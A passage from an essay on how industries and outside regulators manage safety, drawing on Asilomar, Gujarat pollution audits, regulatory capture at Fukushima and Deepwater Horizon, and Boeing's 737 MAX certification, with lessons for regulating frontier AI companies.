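In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies, since in both industries one company's mistake can hurt the others. AI companies do share this risk to their reputations, but they also compete for the same customers, and a firm that shows a rival how to fix a weakness may also help it build a better product.

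### Asilomar

Molecular biologists set safeguards before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a modified gut bacterium might spread a cancer gene or a poison. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

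In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw the grants of anyone who broke them. It later withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval.

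No one has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments. But the danger was probably small, since the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence accumulated. The clean record therefore cannot show how well the rules would have worked against a serious hazard. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions were unnecessary. Other critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they were making public policy in private.

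The conditions were unusually good for restraint. Most of the scientists worked at universities and had little money at stake, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. They and their assistants would have been the first to fall ill if something went wrong. One funder could punish most of those who cheated. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted experiments at Harvard that it had doubts about and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the panel accepted the federal guidelines with a few additions. Outsiders can apparently reach a sensible decision about a difficult technology if they have time and someone willing to explain it.

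### Wall Street's own regulators

Industry-run regulators in American finance have much stronger powers than Responsible Care ever had. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can investigate stockbrokers, fine them and bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Google's proposed body for AI would follow this model, which Lawfare also recommends because financial regulators have been refining it for nearly a century.

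Much of that refining gave the government more power. According to the Cato Institute (2026), experience exposed gaps in self-regulation, and in 1975 Congress let the SEC review and change more of the industry's rules. Even then, the private regulator could miss misconduct that benefited its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined dealers' price quotes for 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq stock market. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares dealers hardly ever quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began using odd eighths almost immediately. In 1996 the SEC censured the industry-run predecessor of FINRA for failing to police the dealers.

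Two professors using public data had found something that the industry's own regulator, with full access, had either missed or tolerated. But the government does not always do better. The SEC, like FINRA, failed to catch Bernard Madoff, a former Nasdaq chairman who stole billions of dollars from investors before confessing in 2008.

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, draws lessons for AI from the financial system in a Roosevelt Institute article (2026). He accepts that an industry-run body could be part of AI regulation, but not all of it. Others doubt that it would be strict enough. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who says that most technology vendors lack the capacity to regulate themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls the opposite complaint, that such bodies exercise government power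 without answering to voters. Both complaints could be right, since a private regulator might be lenient with its largest members and overbearing with everyone else.

### Who pays the auditor?

Gujarat has a lot of heavy industry and severe pollution. Since 1996, a court order has required many of its factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

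| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who measured some factories again |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year |

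Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers measured the same chimneys and found that 59% of the factories did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that would pass. The auditors had the skill to measure smoke, but one who reported the truth would probably have lost the client, and factories often paid less than an honest audit would have cost.

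Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The factories then cut their pollution moderately, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Managers knew no more about their emissions than before, but they could no longer count on a false report. Because the reform changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. The reform also depended on a state that could punish violators. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a conflict of interest can make an expert's report unreliable, and that people can correct much of the damage without finding better experts. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

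### When do inspections work?

The best evidence for outside regulators comes from California, where the state's safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close, although they could have missed a small loss.

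These firms already had reasons to prevent injuries, which raise their insurance costs and take experienced workers off the job. Yet a short visit from an official, who surely knew less about the machines than the people running them, made the workplace safer. The employers had either missed some of the hazards or not yet fixed them.

In Gujarat, extra inspections achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and her colleagues, reports an experiment with 960 factories in which the regulator roughly doubled its visits to half of them. Inspectors found more violations at those factories but imposed hardly any more of the penalties that factories feared, such as closure, and average pollution barely changed.

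The extra visits went to factories picked at random, whereas officials normally chose which factories to visit. The officials had poor information, but they had a fair idea which factories were the worst offenders, and they reserved their harshest penalties for these. Random visits mostly found moderate offenders that the regulator was never going to close down. The researchers estimated that visits the officials chose themselves reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits.

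Random inspections worked in California but not in Gujarat, probably because California's inspectors could order repairs and fine employers for ordinary violations, while Gujarat's main penalties were too drastic to use on any but the worst polluters. Studies of workplace safety elsewhere fit this explanation. A 2016 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties, but not when they don't.

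In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied inspections that the federal workplace-safety agency had assigned partly at random. They found that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, a fall of 9%. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

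Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a market in pollution permits in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025). They studied 317 factories in Surat, Gujarat, all with devices in their chimneys that measured smoke continuously. About half, chosen at random, also had to hold a permit for every kilogram of particles they released, within a total set by the state, and lost money from a deposit if they fell short. Those factories released 20% to 30% less than the others, which remained under the old rules. Outsiders set the limit and the financial penalty, but each factory decided how to cut its smoke, or whether to buy permits from factories that could cut theirs more cheaply. This is close to the arrangement that did best in the worked model, except that the limit applied to the whole group.

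### Can any of this apply to rare catastrophes?

All these studies relied on counting many events. The Responsible Care accident data included 304 accidents over about 24,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year). If each plant had a disastrous accident only once in 10,000 years, the same data would contain two or three. A programme that halved the risk would reduce that to one or two, and no statistical method could distinguish that drop from chance.

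Frontier AI would be harder still to study, because there are so few companies. If five companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of ten years without one would be 61%. A safeguard that halved the risk would raise that to 78%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguard had worked, and stronger evidence might come too late to use.

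Researchers could count smaller failures instead, as INPO did with reactor shutdowns. But small failures and large ones can have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, burns and cuts, and a company can reduce those without checking whether a tower is about to overflow with petrol. For the same reason, the California result is good evidence about injuries but weak evidence that inspectors would prevent an explosion.

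The Gujarat audits are more relevant to catastrophes, because auditors want to keep their clients however rare the danger is. If anything, they are more tempted to give false assurances about a rare danger, since these will probably never be exposed. The remedy is harder to transfer. It worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the readings. An independent team can likewise rerun an AI company's safety tests and catch a false report of the results. But if the tests themselves are poor predictors of a catastrophe, both teams will get the same wrong answer.

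## How do outside regulators go wrong?

California's inspectors reduced injuries because they wanted to and had the power to order repairs. Other agencies have come to serve the firms they oversee, and honest agencies have made serious mistakes because they knew too little, moved too slowly or were too cautious. People who would leave safeguards to insiders can point to good examples of each of these failures.

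### How industries get the rules they want

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many economists at the time still assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. A government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

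Voters rarely stop this because each of them loses so little. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. Hardly anyone would study oil quotas to save $25, but the oil companies had a great deal at stake.

Stigler tested the theory on a rule that looked like a safeguard. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which protected the roads but also shielded the railways from a new competitor. He found stricter limits where railway journeys were short, since trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station,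 but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though the damage to the road would have been much the same.

This evidence supports a weaker claim than Stigler's slogan, because an honest highway engineer would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. A writer for ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a more moderate version of the theory from Sam Peltzman, the critic of car safety standards, in which rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favour large firms. For example, a big drug company can afford the tests that the Food and Drug Administration requires more easily than a small one.

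Lobbying is the most visible way for an industry to influence an agency, but the prospect of a job can also influence the agency's officials. Legislators rely on the agency to find out a firm's real costs and risks, so the firm gains if the agency keeps quiet about them. The firm does not need to offer a bribe or make any agreement that an investigator could find, because officials who hope for a job in the industry can see which of their former colleagues were hired.

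*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found signs that American officials protect their chances of getting a job in industry. Federal employees face restrictions on their next job once their base salary passes a threshold. In payroll data on 22 million employees, unusually many earned just under it, especially in agencies with broad regulatory powers. This does not prove that officials go easy on future employers. Officials might hope to impress those employers with their competence instead, and the prospect of a better salary later helps agencies recruit experts.

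Regulators' dependence on an industry for facts may matter more than the prospect of jobs in it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's views and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from honest agreement. Moss and Carpenter also quote the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose 2006 review of research on capture called the evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". They think this is still broadly true, and that people often infer capture merely because an industry liked a decision.

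### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator is one of the clearer cases. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a commission independent of the government, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade", the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

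The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The commission found that both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its electricity. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the agency did not make it. Officials had earlier told utilities that they need not plan for a long blackout, and then asked them to write the justification. The agency also knew about emergency measures that American plants had adopted after the attacks of September 2001, but did not tell TEPCO about them. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

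The agency was also badly informed. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height the company had planned for. TEPCO did not give the agency this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

Tohoku Electric had the same regulator as the owner of Fukushima Daiichi but was more careful. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. The company had built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, partly because one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, had insisted on a high site. Japan's system left safety to each company's judgement, so how well plants were protected varied between companies.

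In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new body's five commissioners make their own decisions, and it comes under the environment ministry instead of the economy ministry. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, and lets the authority apply new standards to old reactors. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first such refusal, and the old agency probably would not have made it.

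### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped. In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found serious faults in the regulator, the Minerals Management Service.

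The service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, issued the permits and enforced the safety rules. The law required it to promote offshore drilling and also to protect workers and the environment. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes the commission's co-chair, Bob Graham, as saying that this conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety". The service tried under several administrations to make companies adopt a documented system for managing safety, but the industry objected, and the rule came only in September 2010, after the disaster.

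The industry also defeated a plan to collect more data on accidents, after the White House budget office accepted its complaints about cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were not reporting many injuries.

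The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found that the Minerals Management Service had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the mammals of the Gulf of Mexico and did not discuss how to stop a blowout in deep water. Six years earlier, a consultant had warned that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work at such depths, but the service had required no changes.

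Randall Luthi, who ran the service from 2007 to 2009, rejected the commission's view that the whole industry had a safety problem. He argued that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel*. That is a good record, but NASA's managers also took past successes as proof of safety. Companies did not have to file reports of near misses, which could have shown how close some of those wells had come to disaster.

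Christopher Carrigan, whose research Moss and Carpenter cite, found that much of the pressure on the service to favour drilling came from voters and the legislators they elected. Those legislators had given the service aims that were hard to reconcile. Critics often call the service a captured agency, but they are only partly right. An agency can share an industry's conflict of interest because the public wants cheap fuel and the government wants revenue.

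The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, divided the service's work among separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. Graham and his co-chair William Reilly said this did not go far enough, because all three still reported to the same undersecretary. The commission wanted an independent safety agency within the department, but Congress did not create one. The commission recommended regular third-party audits and safety cases like those in the North Sea. It also wanted the industry to police itself, in addition to government enforcement.

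### Mistakes without capture

The Minerals Management Service could have failed in the Gulf even if the industry had not captured it. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing deepwater wells there rose from 65 to more than 600, but the service had 55 inspectors in 1985 and only 58 some 20 years later. ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms, says commission* quotes the commission's finding that neither the inspectors nor the senior officials had the experience or training to oversee deepwater drilling. Oil companies had also handed much of the work to contractors, but the service still mainly regulated the leaseholders.

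Officials who do understand a technology may still act too slowly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI. Early on, a government can easily change how a technology develops but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) adds that American agencies must follow so many procedures to make a rule that they often avoid making or updating one. They issue informal guidance instead, which gives the public less say.

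Disasters speed up rule-making, but they also focus attention on the last accident, when the next may be different. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required tankers to have double hulls. The rule was sensible for tankers, but it did nothing to prevent a spill from a well under 5,000 feet of water. In 2010 crews fought the spill from the Macondo well with the same kinds of floating barriers, skimmers and dispersants used in Alaska 21 years before. Moss and Carpenter report a similar pattern in American mines, where inspectors become more aggressive after a well-publicised disaster, though the most publicised hazard is not always the worst.

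### Too much caution

Regulators can also be too careful, because the public blames them for harms they allow but rarely for benefits they delay. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives in the next year but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 5,000 people. Approving it now would save a net 750 lives on average. But if the drug had the defect, the official who approved it would have to explain 5,000 deaths. An official who waited a year for more tests would probably hear no complaints, because the 1,000 people who died in the meantime would not have known that the drug could save them.

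*Counterpoint*, by Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer in *Communications of the ACM*, uses this argument to defend permissionless innovation in AI. Under this policy, people may develop and use a technology without prior approval, and the state intervenes mainly after something goes wrong. O'Sullivan and Thierer would rely on courts, insurance, industry self-regulation and existing consumer law, with narrow new rules for the hardest problems. They say slow approval of misoprostol, a stomach-ulcer drug, led to up to 15,000 deaths. They also cite a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars would cause 15,500 additional road deaths, and a 25% delay would cause 112,400.

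Such estimates depend on their assumptions. The driverless-car figures assume that the cars will be much safer than human drivers, which no one could have known without testing the cars. Delay can also save lives. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities.

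Still, excess caution can kill many people. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more people died because they then heated their homes less than died from the accident itself. A regulator that counts only radiation deaths would miss these deaths.

Permissionless innovation works best where mistakes are small and reversible. O'Sullivan and Thierer partly accept this, since they allow that existential threats may need stricter control. But in 2018 they thought AI that might pose such threats was still far off, so they did not have to say who would decide when it had arrived.

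### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The argument that regulators can be too cautious has recently changed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 to separate regulating reactors from promoting them. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to take account of the benefits of nuclear power. In the new statement, from January 2025, the NRC still puts protecting the public first, but says it will do so by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

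President Trump then reduced the NRC's independence. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. In May he gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and told it to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk. He also gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause and had acted illegally.

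A separate order let the Energy Department approve some test reactors itself, although the department also promotes nuclear power. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had loosened its internal safety rules for these reactors and shared the new rules with the companies but not with the public.

In his May order, Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides of doing so. The order said only two of the reactors the commission had approved since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Delay also harms people, because coal and gas plants pollute the air while a new reactor waits for approval. Supporters of the changes also argue that an elected president should be able to direct officials who make such choices. The NRC can evidently work faster, since in December 2025 its staff finished reviewing the safety of a TerraPower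 reactor in Wyoming well ahead of the original schedule.

Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that political control would make the commission less able to put safety first. The NRC licensed the two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2012. They opened about seven years late, more because of construction problems and the main contractor's bankruptcy than because of regulation.

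The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because deadlines and dismissals affect regulators differently. A deadline makes an agency decide sooner but still lets it say no. A commissioner who can lose her job for saying no is under pressure to say yes, particularly when the president has publicly promised more reactors. Congress could have had faster reviews without the dismissals, so the case against excess caution does not justify the dismissals.

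### Capture in AI policy

AI regulators could have most of these problems at once. Dickinson argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because agencies lack the expertise to write detailed rules alone. Officials would also have to guess how the technology would develop, "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Carvão and colleagues point out that companies can capture regulators without corruption, because they know more, hire former officials and help decide which problems the government discusses.

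In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the AI industry might influence regulators. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, and ten influence over academics, whose research regulators might otherwise use to check what companies tell them. These opinions don't measure what the companies had achieved, but they fit the case of leaded petrol, where the leaded petrol industry paid for most of the research.

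Some critics accuse AI companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller rivals, as Stigler's theory predicts. Moss and Carpenter think industries now try to weaken rules more often than they try to obtain them. An AI agency could face both pressures, since a large company might support a licence that its rivals could not afford and oppose any test that its own models might fail.

Dickinson would avoid the problem by relying on general laws against fraud, negligence and other wrongs. Judges can apply these laws to new technologies case by case, for example to fraud committed with a cloned voice, and no single industry can easily capture the whole court system. But courts cannot collect more than a company owns, so this approach works much better for everyday harms than for catastrophes.

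### Repair the regulator or remove it?

Capture means that a regulator has acquired the insiders' conflict of interest. This is a poor reason to let the insiders decide, since they have the same conflict and usually a stronger one. A better conclusion would depend on how far the capture has gone.

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if it does not. Suppose a safety rule would bring $10 billion in benefits at a cost of $3 billion, and industry influence makes it $4 billion less valuable. The capture is weak because the rule is still worth $3 billion, and removing it would be a mistake. If the influence cost $8 billion, the capture would be strong, and society would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but the evidence Dal Bó found is too thin to show how rare.

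The worked model gives a similar answer. Take a builder whose bias is 0.2, and a regulator whose estimates of the hazard are typically off by 0.1:

| Who sets the safeguard | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The builder | 0.040 |
| The regulator, with no bias | 0.010 |
| The regulator, with half the builder's bias | 0.020 |
| The regulator, with all the builder's bias | 0.050 |
| The regulator, too cautious by 0.2 | 0.050 |

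A completely captured regulator does worse than the builder, because it has the builder's bias without the builder's knowledge. But leaving the choice to the builder is better only once the regulator has taken on about 87% of that bias. Excess caution can be just as harmful in this model, though much less so where a weak safeguard could lead to a catastrophe.

Even Stigler thought regulation could be improved. He considered it useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, and wrote that the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward its members "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Japan tried something like this when it moved its nuclear regulator out of the economy ministry and restricted its staff from going back. Moss and Carpenter list other protections, including courts that can strike down badly reasoned decisions,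 agency staff whose job is to argue against the majority, and expert careers that do not depend on the industry.

Making the regulator independent would not have been enough in the Gulf of Mexico. If Congress had separated safety regulation from revenue collection in 1985 and changed nothing else, 58 inspectors without training in deepwater drilling would still have been overseeing more than 600 wells. They would have had less reason to defer to the oil companies but would still have needed someone to explain the wells to them.

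## Can outsiders use the builders' knowledge without leaving them the decision?

Governments have several ways to get insiders to explain a technology to officials while keeping the final decision for themselves. Most of these rely on people who work with the technology to say what they know, sometimes against their employer's wishes.

### Plans that firms write and officials check

A regulator can require each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach with older rules that specify either a technology or a result. For a hamburger factory, a technology rule might require a certain oven, and a result rule might limit the bacteria in the finished meat. A management-based rule requires the factory to list each step where the meat could become contaminated, choose a control for each step, and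 keep records for inspectors. American meat plants have had to do this since the late 1990s.

The approach suits industries whose plants differ too much for one detailed rule to fit them all. But as an earlier version of the paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001), points out, the approach also moves discretion from the regulator to the firm, because the firm chooses the controls. Officials have to step in at several stages of production and judge whether the firm is managing its hazards well, though what counts as good management is often unclear.

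Such plans can change what firms do. A 2007 study by the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories. Those in states that required planning for toxic chemicals cut their releases more than factories elsewhere, though the benefit seemed to fade after about six years. Responsible Care had asked chemical firms for similar management practices but did not reduce pollution, perhaps because the law did not require them.

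A safety case is stricter, because the firm must convince the regulator that its system is safe enough before operating it. Britain brought in safety cases for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas escaped and exploded. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier and found little wrong.

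Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that such inspections were superficial. He recommended safety cases and wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator's safety case must identify whatever could cause a major accident and show that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, the operator must add safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. The operator's engineers choose the measures, and the Executive decides whether to accept the case.

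British waters have not had another platform disaster on that scale, but such disasters are so rare that this proves little. Safety cases can also fail badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, written mostly by its maker, BAE Systems. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident and found that the people involved had treated the document as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after some 30 years of flying. The safety case left more than 40% of the hazards marked "open". An official who reads a safety case has to notice what is missing from it, which takes more knowledge than checking a valve against a rule.

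### Pilots, inspectors and whistleblowers

Plans cover the failures a firm expects. To learn about the others, a regulator needs reports from people who saw something go wrong. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

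The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, asked pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have reported to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, provided there was no accident or crime. NASA has received roughly two million reports.

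NASA can issue a warning, but it can't ground an aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, several American pilots complained about the model through NASA's reporting system, and one captain called its manual badly inadequate. The model kept flying until a second one crashed. In a similar system for frontier AI, it would also be harder to protect the people who report. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, so readers could often guess which one a report was about.

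Inspectors who work at a plant can see what happens there without waiting for a report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They watch repairs, attend meetings and talk to operators, so they pick up some of the knowledge that engineers cannot put into writing. They may also come to see the plant's staff as colleagues, so the commission has limited how long an inspector stays at one site. Daily access doesn't guarantee that inspectors will prevent serious damage, since the Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through the top of its reactor.

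If managers are hiding something, officials may learn of it only from an employee. The law can protect that employee from dismissal and offer a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Legal protection does little if nobody enforces it, as OceanGate's director of marine operations discovered when the workplace-safety agency never began its investigation. An employee may be wrong or have seen only part of the evidence, so officials still need to be able to judge the complaint.

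### Insurers as inspectors

Compulsory insurance gives a private company a reason to investigate the danger. In the 19th century, when steam boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered. Such an insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. If the law requires operators to have insurance, the insurer in effect decides who may operate.

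An American nuclear utility stands to lose money, as well as reputation, if another utility's reactor has an accident. Each large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every such reactor must contribute up to about $160 million, for a total of roughly $16 billion. But the law caps the industry's liability at about that total, and the Fukushima accident has cost roughly ten times as much. For damage above the cap, a utility has no more financial reason to take care than the firm in Shavell's example that could not pay for the harm it caused.

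Boiler insurers could base their premiums on a long record of explosions. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to guess the premium or rely on the developer's account of the risk. In 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

All these methods bring the builders' knowledge to an official or an insurer. Delegated certification instead gives the builders part of the official's decision, by letting a firm's own staff approve the product on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has long relied on this because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. Boeing paid the salaries of the roughly 1,500 employees who did this work there, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

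Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines could make it unstable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

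Boeing had strong financial reasons to present the MAX as a minor change to an old aircraft. Airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to it without simulator training, and Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Managers kept a countdown clock for the programme's deadlines in a conference room.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four occasions on which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA apparently did not tell it what they knew:

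| When | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes four seconds. | Four representatives knew of the result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. |
| 2013 | Colleagues planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training. | A representative agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it. |
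| 2016 | Pilots might struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly, and a faulty sensor might affect it. | A representative raised this inside Boeing, which did not deal with it properly, but did not tell the FAA. |
| 2017–18 | Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work. | One representative knew and did not tell the FAA. |

The representatives had the right expertise. One had asked as early as 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. But in a Boeing survey the next year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Withholding information was also sometimes legal. Boeing had no legal duty to pass on the simulator result, for example, though the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the law should have required it.

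In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, wrote to the manager in charge of the 737 that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would stop production over such problems. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation; Boeing increased production instead of stopping it.

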